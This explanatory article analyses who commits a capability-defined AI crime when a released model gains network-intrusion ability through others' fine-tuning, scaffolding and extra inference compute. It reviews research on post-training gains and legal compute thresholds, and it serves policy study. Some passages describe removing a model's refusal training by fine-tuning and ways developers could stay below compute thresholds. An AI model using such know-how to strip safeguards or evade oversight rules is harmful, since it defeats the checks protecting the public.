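# Who commits the crime when an AI model becomes dangerous after its training? Fine-tuning, scaffolding and inference compute

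## What is a capability-defined AI offense, and why is it unclear who commits it?

A capability-defined AI offense is a crime defined by what an AI model can do, such as break into computer networks without human help, rather than by how much computing went into it. Lawmakers have begun to propose such crimes, but a general offense of training a dangerous model still exists mainly in bills. It is unclear who commits the offense because a model can lack the forbidden ability when its original maker finishes with it and acquire that ability months later through other people's work.

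Suppose a statute forbids AI that can take over a standard test network, with a threshold of 50% success. Three parties who have never met work on the same model in turn. A trainer, the firm that builds the original or "base" model, spends 5×10^23 FLOP on it and releases the weights for anyone to download. A modifier fine-tunes that model with a further 5×10^22 FLOP and publishes the result. A deployer downloads the modified model, adds scaffolding, and lets it try each task ten times. The trainer's and modifier's models both fall below the threshold, but the deployer's system meets it.

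### What each party did

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them, called its architecture. It takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the weights. A program compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters, or weights, plus its architecture. Anyone who has both can copy, run or change the model, and a trainer who has released them cannot recall them.

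One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is the total number of operations used to set a model's weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. By that rule, 5×10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 7 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens. This is a modest amount, since OpenAI used roughly 3×10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020.

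Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data or tasks. The modifier starts from the trainer's weights instead of random ones, trains the model on, say, worked examples of network intrusion, and ends up with different weights. A broader term, post-training, covers any training after the first large run, whoever does it. The modifier in the example spends a tenth of what the trainer spent, and many real fine-tuning runs cost far less. Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. The example leaves it out because it would add a fourth contributor, the maker of the stronger model.

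Scaffolding is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory, plans or copies of itself without changing its weights. In a simple version, the program passes the task to the model, runs any computer command in the reply, adds the output to the model's input, and repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. With scaffolding, a model that could otherwise only describe an intrusion can carry out the steps and react to what happens.

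Inference compute is the FLOP used to run a finished model. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so the deployer uses around 1.4×10^16 FLOP for ten tries of 100,000 tokens each, some 35 million times less than the base model took to train. A deployer can use more inference compute for longer reasoning on a single try or, as here, for more tries.

Some invented success rates show how these contributions combine.

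| Arrangement | Success on one try | At least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 1% | 10% |
| Base model with scaffolding | 2% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 4% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned model with scaffolding | 8% | 57% |

If a single try succeeds with probability p, then all ten fail with probability (1 − p)^10, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10, which exceeds 50% when p is above about 6.7%. The formula assumes that the tries are independent. With real models this often overstates the chance of success, because whatever defeats one try tends to defeat the next. The deployer also needs some way to tell which try worked, which is easy when the goal is control of a machine and much harder when it is, for example, a laboratory recipe that nobody has carried out. The result also depends on how the statute defines the test. If it scored every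 try separately, the deployer would be at 8%, far below the 50% threshold.

On these numbers the deployer needs everything. Without the fine-tuning it reaches 18%, without the scaffolding 34%, and without the repeated tries 8%.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another party's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other techniques, but not for people who use a model unchanged. This category is too coarse for criminal law because it groups modifiers who change the model's weights with deployers who don't, a difference that may matter to a statute about training. It is also too narrow because it would exclude a deployer who only paid for more tries, even though extra tries have a larger effect than either of the other additions in the table.

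### The parts of a crime

Criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, according to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers. The act element, or *actus reus*, covers the defendant's physical conduct, any circumstances on which guilt depends (such as the goods being stolen) and, for many crimes, a result (such as the victim's death). A statute could treat a dangerous ability as either a circumstance or a result. If the crime is releasing a model that has the ability, the ability is a circumstance and must exist on the day of release. If the crime is causing a model to have the ability, the ability is a result and may arise later. The trainer in the example could therefore avoid liability under the first wording but still face it under the second.

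The state of mind is the mental element, or *mens rea*. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, ranks four levels of it. A modifier who fine-tunes a model to produce the ability acts with intent (the Code's word is "purposely"). One who has a different goal but is practically certain that the ability will appear acts knowingly. One who is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will appear and goes ahead anyway is reckless. One who fails to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have noticed it is negligent.

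The mental state a statute requires can decide the case. According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes require knowledge of the facts that make the conduct criminal, but not knowledge of the law. Some regulatory crimes require willfulness, so the defendant must also have known the act was unlawful. Recklessness is easier to prove, but still requires awareness of a danger. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security recounts, two dogs killed a neighbor of their owner after repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs. The owner had not wanted anyone to die, but the state's supreme court held that implied malice, the mental element of the murder charge, required awareness that her conduct endangered life, "no more, and no less". A trainer whose own tests showed that the base model was one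 cheap step from the forbidden ability would be in a somewhat similar position to that owner, unlike a trainer who had no such warning.

The state of mind must also exist at the time of the act. Suppose the trainer releases the weights in March with no reason for concern, and reads in September that someone has turned the model into a burglar's tool. Regret or indifference in September cannot make the March release a crime. The trainer's state of mind in September might matter if the trainer then does something new, such as publishing an update, or ignores a legal duty to act. The result can come later than both the act and the state of mind. Someone who mails poisoned chocolates is guilty of murder even if the victim eats them a week later. The delay therefore does not automatically give a defense to a trainer who already knew the risk in March.

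Where the crime includes a result, the prosecution must also prove causation. Courts usually start by asking whether the result would have occurred without the defendant's contribution, which is called the but-for test. On the figures in the table, the trainer, the modifier and the deployer each satisfy it. The company that made the chips presumably does too, so courts also require legal or "proximate" cause, which excludes contributions too remote to deserve blame. A later person's free, deliberate and informed act often cuts an earlier contributor off from the result. Foreseeability weighs in favor of holding the earlier contributor responsible, and Just Security describes prosecutors, courts and juries as looking to whether the harm was a natural and probable consequence of a product's design or deployment. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors declined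 to charge the company or its engineers. They charged the person closest to the harm, a backup driver who had been distracted by a streaming device. That was one decision by prosecutors and sets no precedent.

Complicity is guilt for helping or encouraging a crime that another person commits. The helper need not perform the forbidden act, but the mental element is stricter. Aiding and abetting typically requires an affirmative act of help, done with the purpose that the crime succeed, and Just Security stresses that mere knowledge is not enough. An AI statute can include this form of guilt directly. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling Americas Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would punish anyone who willfully violates its prohibitions, attempts or conspires to do so, or aids and abets a violation. But complicity normally requires that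 someone committed the crime. If the deployer never ran the test and had no idea that its arrangement would pass, there may be no guilty principal for the trainer or the modifier to have helped.

### Compute or capability

A compute-defined offense uses a number of operations as its threshold. S. 2938, a Senate bill of 2025, would define an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. It would bar anyone who doesn't comply with its rules from deploying such a system, and the text at Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1,000,000 for each day of violation. This method is attractive because a developer can calculate the total before starting and an investigator can check it afterwards against records of chips and electricity, without either needing to know what the model can do.

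Training compute doesn't reveal it either. The trainer and the modifier together used 5.5×10^23 FLOP, about one 180th of the threshold in S. 2938. Even the lower threshold of 10^25 operations in the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports, is about eighteen times that total. The deployer did no training, so it adds nothing to the total.

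A capability-defined offense directly targets what lawmakers fear, and it would cover the deployer's arrangement however little computing went into it. But a developer may not know whether a model meets the definition until someone has tested it, and the result can change with the tools and the number of tries. Broad wording is also a problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits their bill would ban.

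That bill is still a proposal in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and The Standard gives the same status for both the House and Senate versions. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers act before then. At the start of December 2026, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described one House member's work on a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, which concerned incident reporting, disclosure and audits. The frontier-AI statutes enacted by California, New York and Illinois rest on similar duties of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such duties fall well short of making it a crime to create the model. Legislators have defined narrower crimes more clearly. Williams and colleagues point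 to the UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which in 2025 proposed to criminalize AI models optimized to create child sexual abuse material.

So a compute-defined offense may catch nobody in the example, while a capability-defined offense describes a result that three parties contributed to. If one firm had done all the work, there would be little question about who committed the crime. But the three parties are strangers, and each can truthfully say that their own contribution would not have met the capability test by itself, so it isn't obvious who committed it.

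Who commits the offense depends largely on whether the statute tests a model or a system. Sun and colleagues define a system as a model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. If the statute forbids a system, the deployer assembled the forbidden object. If it forbids a model, one could argue that the modifier (or even the trainer) made the forbidden object, because the ability was in the weights all along and the scaffolding and the ten tries are only the conditions of the test. At least one court has had to choose between an application's developers and the developer of its underlying model. In the AlienChat case in China, which Sun and colleagues discuss, the court convicted the developers of a chatbot application of producing obscene materials. It held them at fault, rather than the model's developer, because it found that the application's own components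 had elicited the output. That crime concerned material that had been produced, whereas a court applying a capability-defined offense would have to decide who produced an ability, possibly before anyone had used it.

It would also have to find someone with the required state of mind, and the relevant knowledge is spread across different parties. Williams and colleagues note that downstream developers may lack the access or information to identify the risks of their own modifications, and that upstream developers are unlikely to predict every modification others will make. They add that a legitimate improvement can raise the risk without anyone intending it. In the example, the modifier might have wanted a better tool for defending networks, and the deployer only to save time.

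## How can a modest model gain dangerous abilities after its main training?

A modest model can gain abilities after its main training when someone trains it further, writes software that makes better use of what it has learned, or pays for more computing each time it runs. The success rates in the example of the trainer, the modifier and the deployer are fictional, but researchers have measured gains from each of these changes. Most measurements on small open models concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. They show how fast a small model can improve at a hard task, but they don't show that it could learn to take over a network. Most of the evidence on hacking comes from the largest models.

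Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such gains on one scale. Ten extra points on a mathematics test aren't equivalent to ten on a reading test, so they asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If the model was trained with compute C, and a similar model would need compute C′ to reach the improved score without the technique, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that, on that test, the technique raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

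They worked mostly from published scores. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights whose makers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20, for fine-tuning that cost about 0.1% of the original training. Some of their other estimates were:

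| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each run, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser | More than 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent software that gives subtasks to copies of the model | More than 10 on one coding test | None | About 80 times |
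| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so a technique that costs 0.01% of that would cost $5,000. They ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often narrow. The fine-tuning that produced InstructGPT improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900 times would have, but it brought no improvement on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues could not tell how much the techniques would help in combination, and they noted that many begin to work only once a model is large enough. A modifier who starts from a very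 weak model may therefore get little from a technique that works well on a stronger one.

### Fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier collects examples of a task done well and continues the model's next-token training on them. If the examples contain worked reasoning as well as answers, the model learns to write out similar reasoning before it answers.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can gain abilities from very little further training. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded faulty items and every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could answer. From the rest they chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights,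 on these examples for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the model got 15 right instead of 8. Its score on a set of PhD-level science questions rose less, from 49.0% to 56.6%. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, so the seven chip-hours used at most about 2.5×10^19 FLOP. That is 1/20,000 of the compute the trainer in the example used for the base model, although s1 started from a model more than four times as large.

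The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random from the pool gave an AIME score of only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours and gave 53.3%, which is too close to the 50.0% from the selected questions to count as a real difference on such a short exam.

s1 is also a case of distillation, because a stronger model wrote the examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same method on a larger scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its reasoning model R1 and fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on them. The Llama version with 8 billion weights scored 50.4% on AIME 2024. In a comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6% and the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%.

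The AIME results suggest that distillation can improve a model's ability and not just its style, since every answer is a whole number that is either right or wrong. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) had reported a dispute over whether small models trained on a stronger model's answers became better or only sounded better. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing an existing model, through distillation or related methods, can save up to about 90% of the training compute a developer would otherwise need.

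Reinforcement learning can work without a stronger model. The modifier supplies problems and an automatic check, such as an answer key or tests for a computer program. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the check scores each one 1 or 0, and the training program adjusts the weights to make solutions like the successful ones more likely.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the arithmetic for a common version. Each solution i gets a value

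A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r_i is its score, r̄ is the average score for the group, σ is the standard deviation of those scores and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive value makes a solution more likely in future and a negative value makes it less likely. If one of eight tries succeeds, the success gets about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

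Where that condition holds, the gains can be large. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%, and that taking the most common of many answers raised it to 86.7%. R1-Zero is a large model, and the paper also reports that for small models, distillation from R1 worked better than the same reinforcement learning.

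Fine-tuning also takes fewer computing resources than it once did. Chan and colleagues describe a method that trains a small set of added values instead of all the weights. On GPT-3, it cut the number of values to train by a factor of about 10,000, with no apparent loss of performance. Combining it with a more compact way of storing the weights reduced the memory needed 15-fold. Developers can also merge models that different people have fine-tuned. In one case, researchers merged a model trained on a language with a model trained on a task, and the result could do the task in that language. Two modifiers could therefore each train a harmless model, and someone else could merge them into a dangerous one.

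Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning does little for a model's general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it produces a statistically significant gain, of about 2%, only once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They also find that fine-tuning can have a large effect on narrow tasks, which is consistent with the s1 result. These narrow gains, which take little compute, are the ones that matter under a statute that forbids one specific ability.

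### Scaffolding

The clearest recent measurement of scaffolding comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests abstract reasoning. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model into unfamiliar games whose rules it must work out. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the same weights, in two harnesses (the software around a model during a test). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

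The harnesses differ in what the model retains. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. Over the many moves of a game, a model that keeps only its notes has to work out again anything they leave out.

Better memory also cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to about $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, so extra inference compute can't explain the improvement.

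Two months earlier, OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the company's explanation. Both models were among the strongest of their time. A small model might gain less from the same memory, because its reasoning has to be good enough to be worth keeping.

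A single person can build effective scaffolding. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land, an independent researcher, built for an earlier ARC test of visual puzzles. Language models generate solutions separately through text, images and computer code. A judge model then reviews all the proposals and their reasoning together and chooses among them. The system solved 72.9% of the puzzles at $38.99 each, when the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2%.

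Land found that models often give fluent, confident reasoning for wrong answers, so choosing among candidates was harder than producing them. His judge could pick out a correct answer that only a minority of the proposals had reached, which a majority vote would have rejected. Asking a model to refine the same answer repeatedly made results worse, because the candidates became too similar. Unlike the gain from the Provider Adapter, Land's gain came partly from the inference compute used to generate many candidates for each puzzle. He also published the source code, so anyone with access to suitable models can reuse his scaffolding without rediscovering what works.

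### Inference compute

A deployer can use extra inference compute for longer reasoning or for more attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls these sequential and parallel scaling. In sequential scaling, the model continues one line of reasoning and can build on or correct its earlier steps. In parallel scaling, it produces separate attempts, and something has to select one. Tree searches combine the two by extending several promising lines and dropping the others.

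Muennighoff and colleagues lengthened s1's reasoning by blocking the stop signal when the model was about to answer and adding the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work and correct a mistake. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or by two problems. The gains leveled off after six such extensions, and with too many the model fell into repetitive loops. When the researchers prompted the model to use up to 512 steps, its reasoning exceeded the maximum length of text it could handle on 12 of the 30 problems. Parallel attempts avoid that limit, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes later versions of s1 that combine them with longer reasoning.

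The formula for the deployer's ten tries extends to any number of tries, k. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

This exceeds 50% once k is greater than ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p), or roughly 0.69/p for small p. The table applies the formula to the fictional success rates from the example, with 100,000 tokens per try.

| Arrangement | Success on one try | Tries needed to pass 50% | Inference compute for those tries |
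|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 1% | 69 | 9.7×10^16 FLOP |
| Base model with scaffolding | 2% | 35 | 4.9×10^16 FLOP |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 4% | 17 | 2.4×10^16 FLOP |
| Fine-tuned model with scaffolding | 8% | 9 | 1.3×10^16 FLOP |

In the original example, the deployer stopped at ten tries, so it needed the modifier's work to pass the test. With 35 tries, the trainer's base model and some scaffolding would have been enough. The modifier's fine-tuning used 5×10^22 FLOP and saved the deployer 26 tries, which together would have used about a millionth as much compute.

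The calculation depends on two assumptions, and both can fail in real systems. The first is that the tries are independent. Suppose the test involves 100 networks, and the model succeeds on one try in five at ten of them and never at the other 90. Its average success rate is 2%, so the formula predicts success at about half of the networks after 35 tries. But the model will have succeeded at nearly all of the ten vulnerable networks and none of the others, or about 10% of the total, and further tries won't help. Whenever difficulty varies from task to task, using the average success rate in the formula overstates the result.

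The second assumption is that the deployer can reliably check whether a try succeeded. Suppose the check recognizes every success but also approves 5% of failures. With p at 2%, out of 1,000 tries it would approve 20 successes and 49 failures. Only 29% of the approved tries would be real successes, and running more tries would not raise that share. Even where success is easy to confirm, as when an attacker takes control of a machine, a defender may notice the failed attempts and shut the attacker out long before the thirty-fifth try.

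The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on narrow cybersecurity tasks and found that success rose steadily with the number of tokens it allowed them. About 8% of the tasks required at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. The newest models continued to improve with budgets above 100 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success in software engineering rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens.

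AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two longer attacks, one of 32 steps on a simulated corporate network and one of 7 steps on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in inference compute improved performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau.

The repeated-attempts formula may partly explain this pattern. Suppose a test contains as many tasks with success rates between 1% and 10% as between 0.1% and 1%. The model will solve most of the easier group with a hundred tries per task and most of the harder group with a thousand, so each tenfold increase in tries adds a similar number of solved tasks. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive the same kind of curve from a more general mathematical model.

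Inference compute helps more on some tasks than on others. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the gains from longer reasoning typically flatten out on its tests, as they did for s1. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects the largest benefits on tasks that have verifiable solutions, involve many steps, or require long, methodical work from humans. Breaking into a network fits this description well, which may be why AISI found no plateau there.

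Ord also proposes that each tenfold increase in inference compute counts as about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in compute for pre-training, the first large training run. By this rule, 100 times the inference is worth about 25 times the pre-training, and 10,000 times is worth about 630. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than usual reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and that much larger increases reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in mathematics and coding. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Ord relies partly on earlier work by Villalobos. Ord also warns that many methods reach a ceiling, so an old model may be unable to use most of a very large inference budget.

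AISI and Irregular, a firm that also evaluates models' hacking skills, concluded in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. A trainer who limits tokens to save money when testing a model before release may miss an ability that a deployer who spends more will find.

### Adding, eliciting and unblocking

A higher score on a test of dangerous ability can mean that someone added the ability, elicited it or unblocked it. Adding an ability means enabling the model to do something it could not do before in any practical number of tries. Eliciting an ability means bringing out something the model could already do but rarely did. Unblocking an ability means removing a safeguard, such as training to refuse certain requests, so that an ability the model already has becomes available.

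The law may have reason to distinguish between adding, eliciting and unblocking an ability. A modifier who adds an ability looks like its maker, while one who elicits it can argue that the trainer made it. Unblocking also raises the question of what the trainer foresaw, since a safeguard against a particular use suggests that the trainer expected someone might attempt that use.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a trainer teaches a model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a downstream developer overrides that training. Chan and colleagues describe the usual safeguards as fragile and easy to remove, and point out that anyone who downloads the weights also avoids the filters a company can apply on its own servers. A test that counts refusals as failures would record a large jump in ability after such a change, even though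 the model had learned nothing new about chemistry.

It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning adds an ability or elicits one the model already had. Many researchers think it mostly elicits. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that their model had already seen a great deal of reasoning during pre-training on trillions of tokens, and that 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. Their data gives this some support, since an automated grader judged only 53.6% of the example solutions to be correct. The model can hardly have learned much mathematics from such examples, but it could have learned to reason at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states more firmly that reasoning ability is latent in a model's weights after pre-training, but it relies on the same s1 experiment and adds no independent evidence.

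Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the claim directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of k tries succeeded. If training had added abilities, the trained models should have solved problems that the originals could not solve even in many tries.

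The trained models did better on a single try, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. In another run, the success rate on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell. Training had made the model use its most successful approaches more often, and it had lost some rarer ones that worked on other problems.

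Lucky guesses can't explain the result. They could produce some correct answers on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the hardest problems that the models had solved. The original model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The researchers also found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance. Their further finding, that the original models would have been likely to write the trained models' solutions, is weaker because it rests on two AIME problems.

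By contrast, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that was distilled from R1, meaning trained on R1's reasoning, solved more problems than the original at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can bring in reasoning patterns that the smaller model lacked. The training examples for s1 also came from a stronger model, so its training may have done more than elicit abilities the model already had. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their original model could not match s1 even when they took the most common of up to 64 answers. But the right answer could have been among those answers without being the most common.

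Cai and colleagues replied to Yue's group in 2026 with a method that combines reinforcement learning with a little distillation. They tested it on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 tries per problem to find those it rarely or never solved, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. The share of test problems that the models could solve in 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning.

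This shows that fine-tuning can extend what a small model can do, perhaps with very little outside help. It doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, since the ordinary runs again failed to extend the model's range and the teacher's solutions brought in outside material. Part of the test was AIME, where lucky guesses can inflate the score at 256 tries. Cai and colleagues also cite studies in which longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning did expand a model's range, and others that reached more favorable conclusions by grading the reasoning itself. Yue and colleagues acknowledged that larger runs, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many steps, might give a different result. Training a model to attack networks would probably involve such interaction, so their findings from single-answer problems may not apply.

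Whether an ability counts as added or elicited also depends on how many times someone tries the task. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It would then appear to lack the ability, though it has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 700 tries. Repeated tries are useful for elicitation only if someone can reliably check the results. Without such a check, as with an untested laboratory recipe, a model that is right once in 256 tries is of little use. Training that makes it right every time changes what people can do with it, even if it could already produce the right answer occasionally.

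In the example, the trainer's base model already succeeded on 1% of tries and the modifier raised this to 4%, so the modifier elicited an existing ability. If the base model had failed thousands of times in a row and the modifier had then trained it on a stronger model's successful intrusions, the modifier would find it much harder to argue that the model already had the ability.

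## Why do training-compute definitions miss these gains, and can they be repaired?

Training-compute definitions miss these gains because fine-tuning adds little training compute, and scaffolding and inference add none. Lawmakers can fix part of the problem by counting later training. Inference is much harder to count, and most legal texts so far do not combine the compute used by unrelated people who modify the same model in turn.

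### The case for counting compute

Developers can calculate training compute in advance, so a law can impose duties before a model exists. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold. This duty is in force and is administrative, not criminal.

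Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. They would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they chose compute because no one can test a model's abilities, or confidently predict them, before it is trained. They also point to arms control, where numerical caps prevent arguments over the meaning of words. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for instance, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

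Compute is also correlated with ability. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the usual form of the relationship:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to data. Adding weights or text shrinks the two fractions. Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer who uses more of it sensibly gets a model that predicts better. A second, S-shaped curve converts loss into success on a particular task. On the steep part of that curve, a small improvement in prediction greatly raises success, so compute is a much better guide to how well a model predicts on average than to any single ability.

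The same formula shows what a compute threshold leaves out. It has no term for the compute used to run the model. The loss it predicts is an average over all kinds of text, and training on a thousand examples of one task would hardly change that average. Its constants also improve as developers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years.

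Even supporters of compute thresholds disagree about whether to count only pre-training compute or also the compute used in post-training and inference, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

### Four routes below a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for loopholes in the AI Act, in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and in Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which required American developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. They found four ways to gain ability without crossing a threshold.

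A developer could avoid a compute threshold by splitting the training into stages. Suppose it trains a model with 7×10^25 FLOP and later continues with another 5×10^25 on general data. Neither stage reaches 10^26, but the total is 1.2×10^26. The Executive Order left it unclear whether the stages should be added together. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26. The AI Act handles this better, because it refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and recital 111 includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before deployment.

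Another route is to reuse an existing model, for example by distillation. A developer could train a large model above the threshold, keep it in-house, and use it to teach a smaller "student" model that stays below the threshold. Whether this works depends on how closely regulators check models that never reach the market. Pistillo and Villalobos would extend the legal duties to any student whose teacher was above the threshold. If the teacher was also below it, they would lower the student's threshold by a factor of up to ten, to match the compute saved.

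A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new, untrained weights and training the result. This saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a correspondingly lower threshold for enlarged models.

The fourth route, heavy use of inference, needs no extra training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the AI Act, the revoked Executive Order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice in September 2026, and found that none attaches any obligation to inference. The list of four routes omits scaffolding, which Pistillo and Villalobos mention only as a subject for later research, though it doubled the success rate in the example.

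Ord thinks inference could break the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds. He estimates that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like one trained with 10^27. His deeper objection is that if inference counted, whether the same weights crossed the threshold would depend on who was running them. Existing thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models and leave dangerous uses to other rules.

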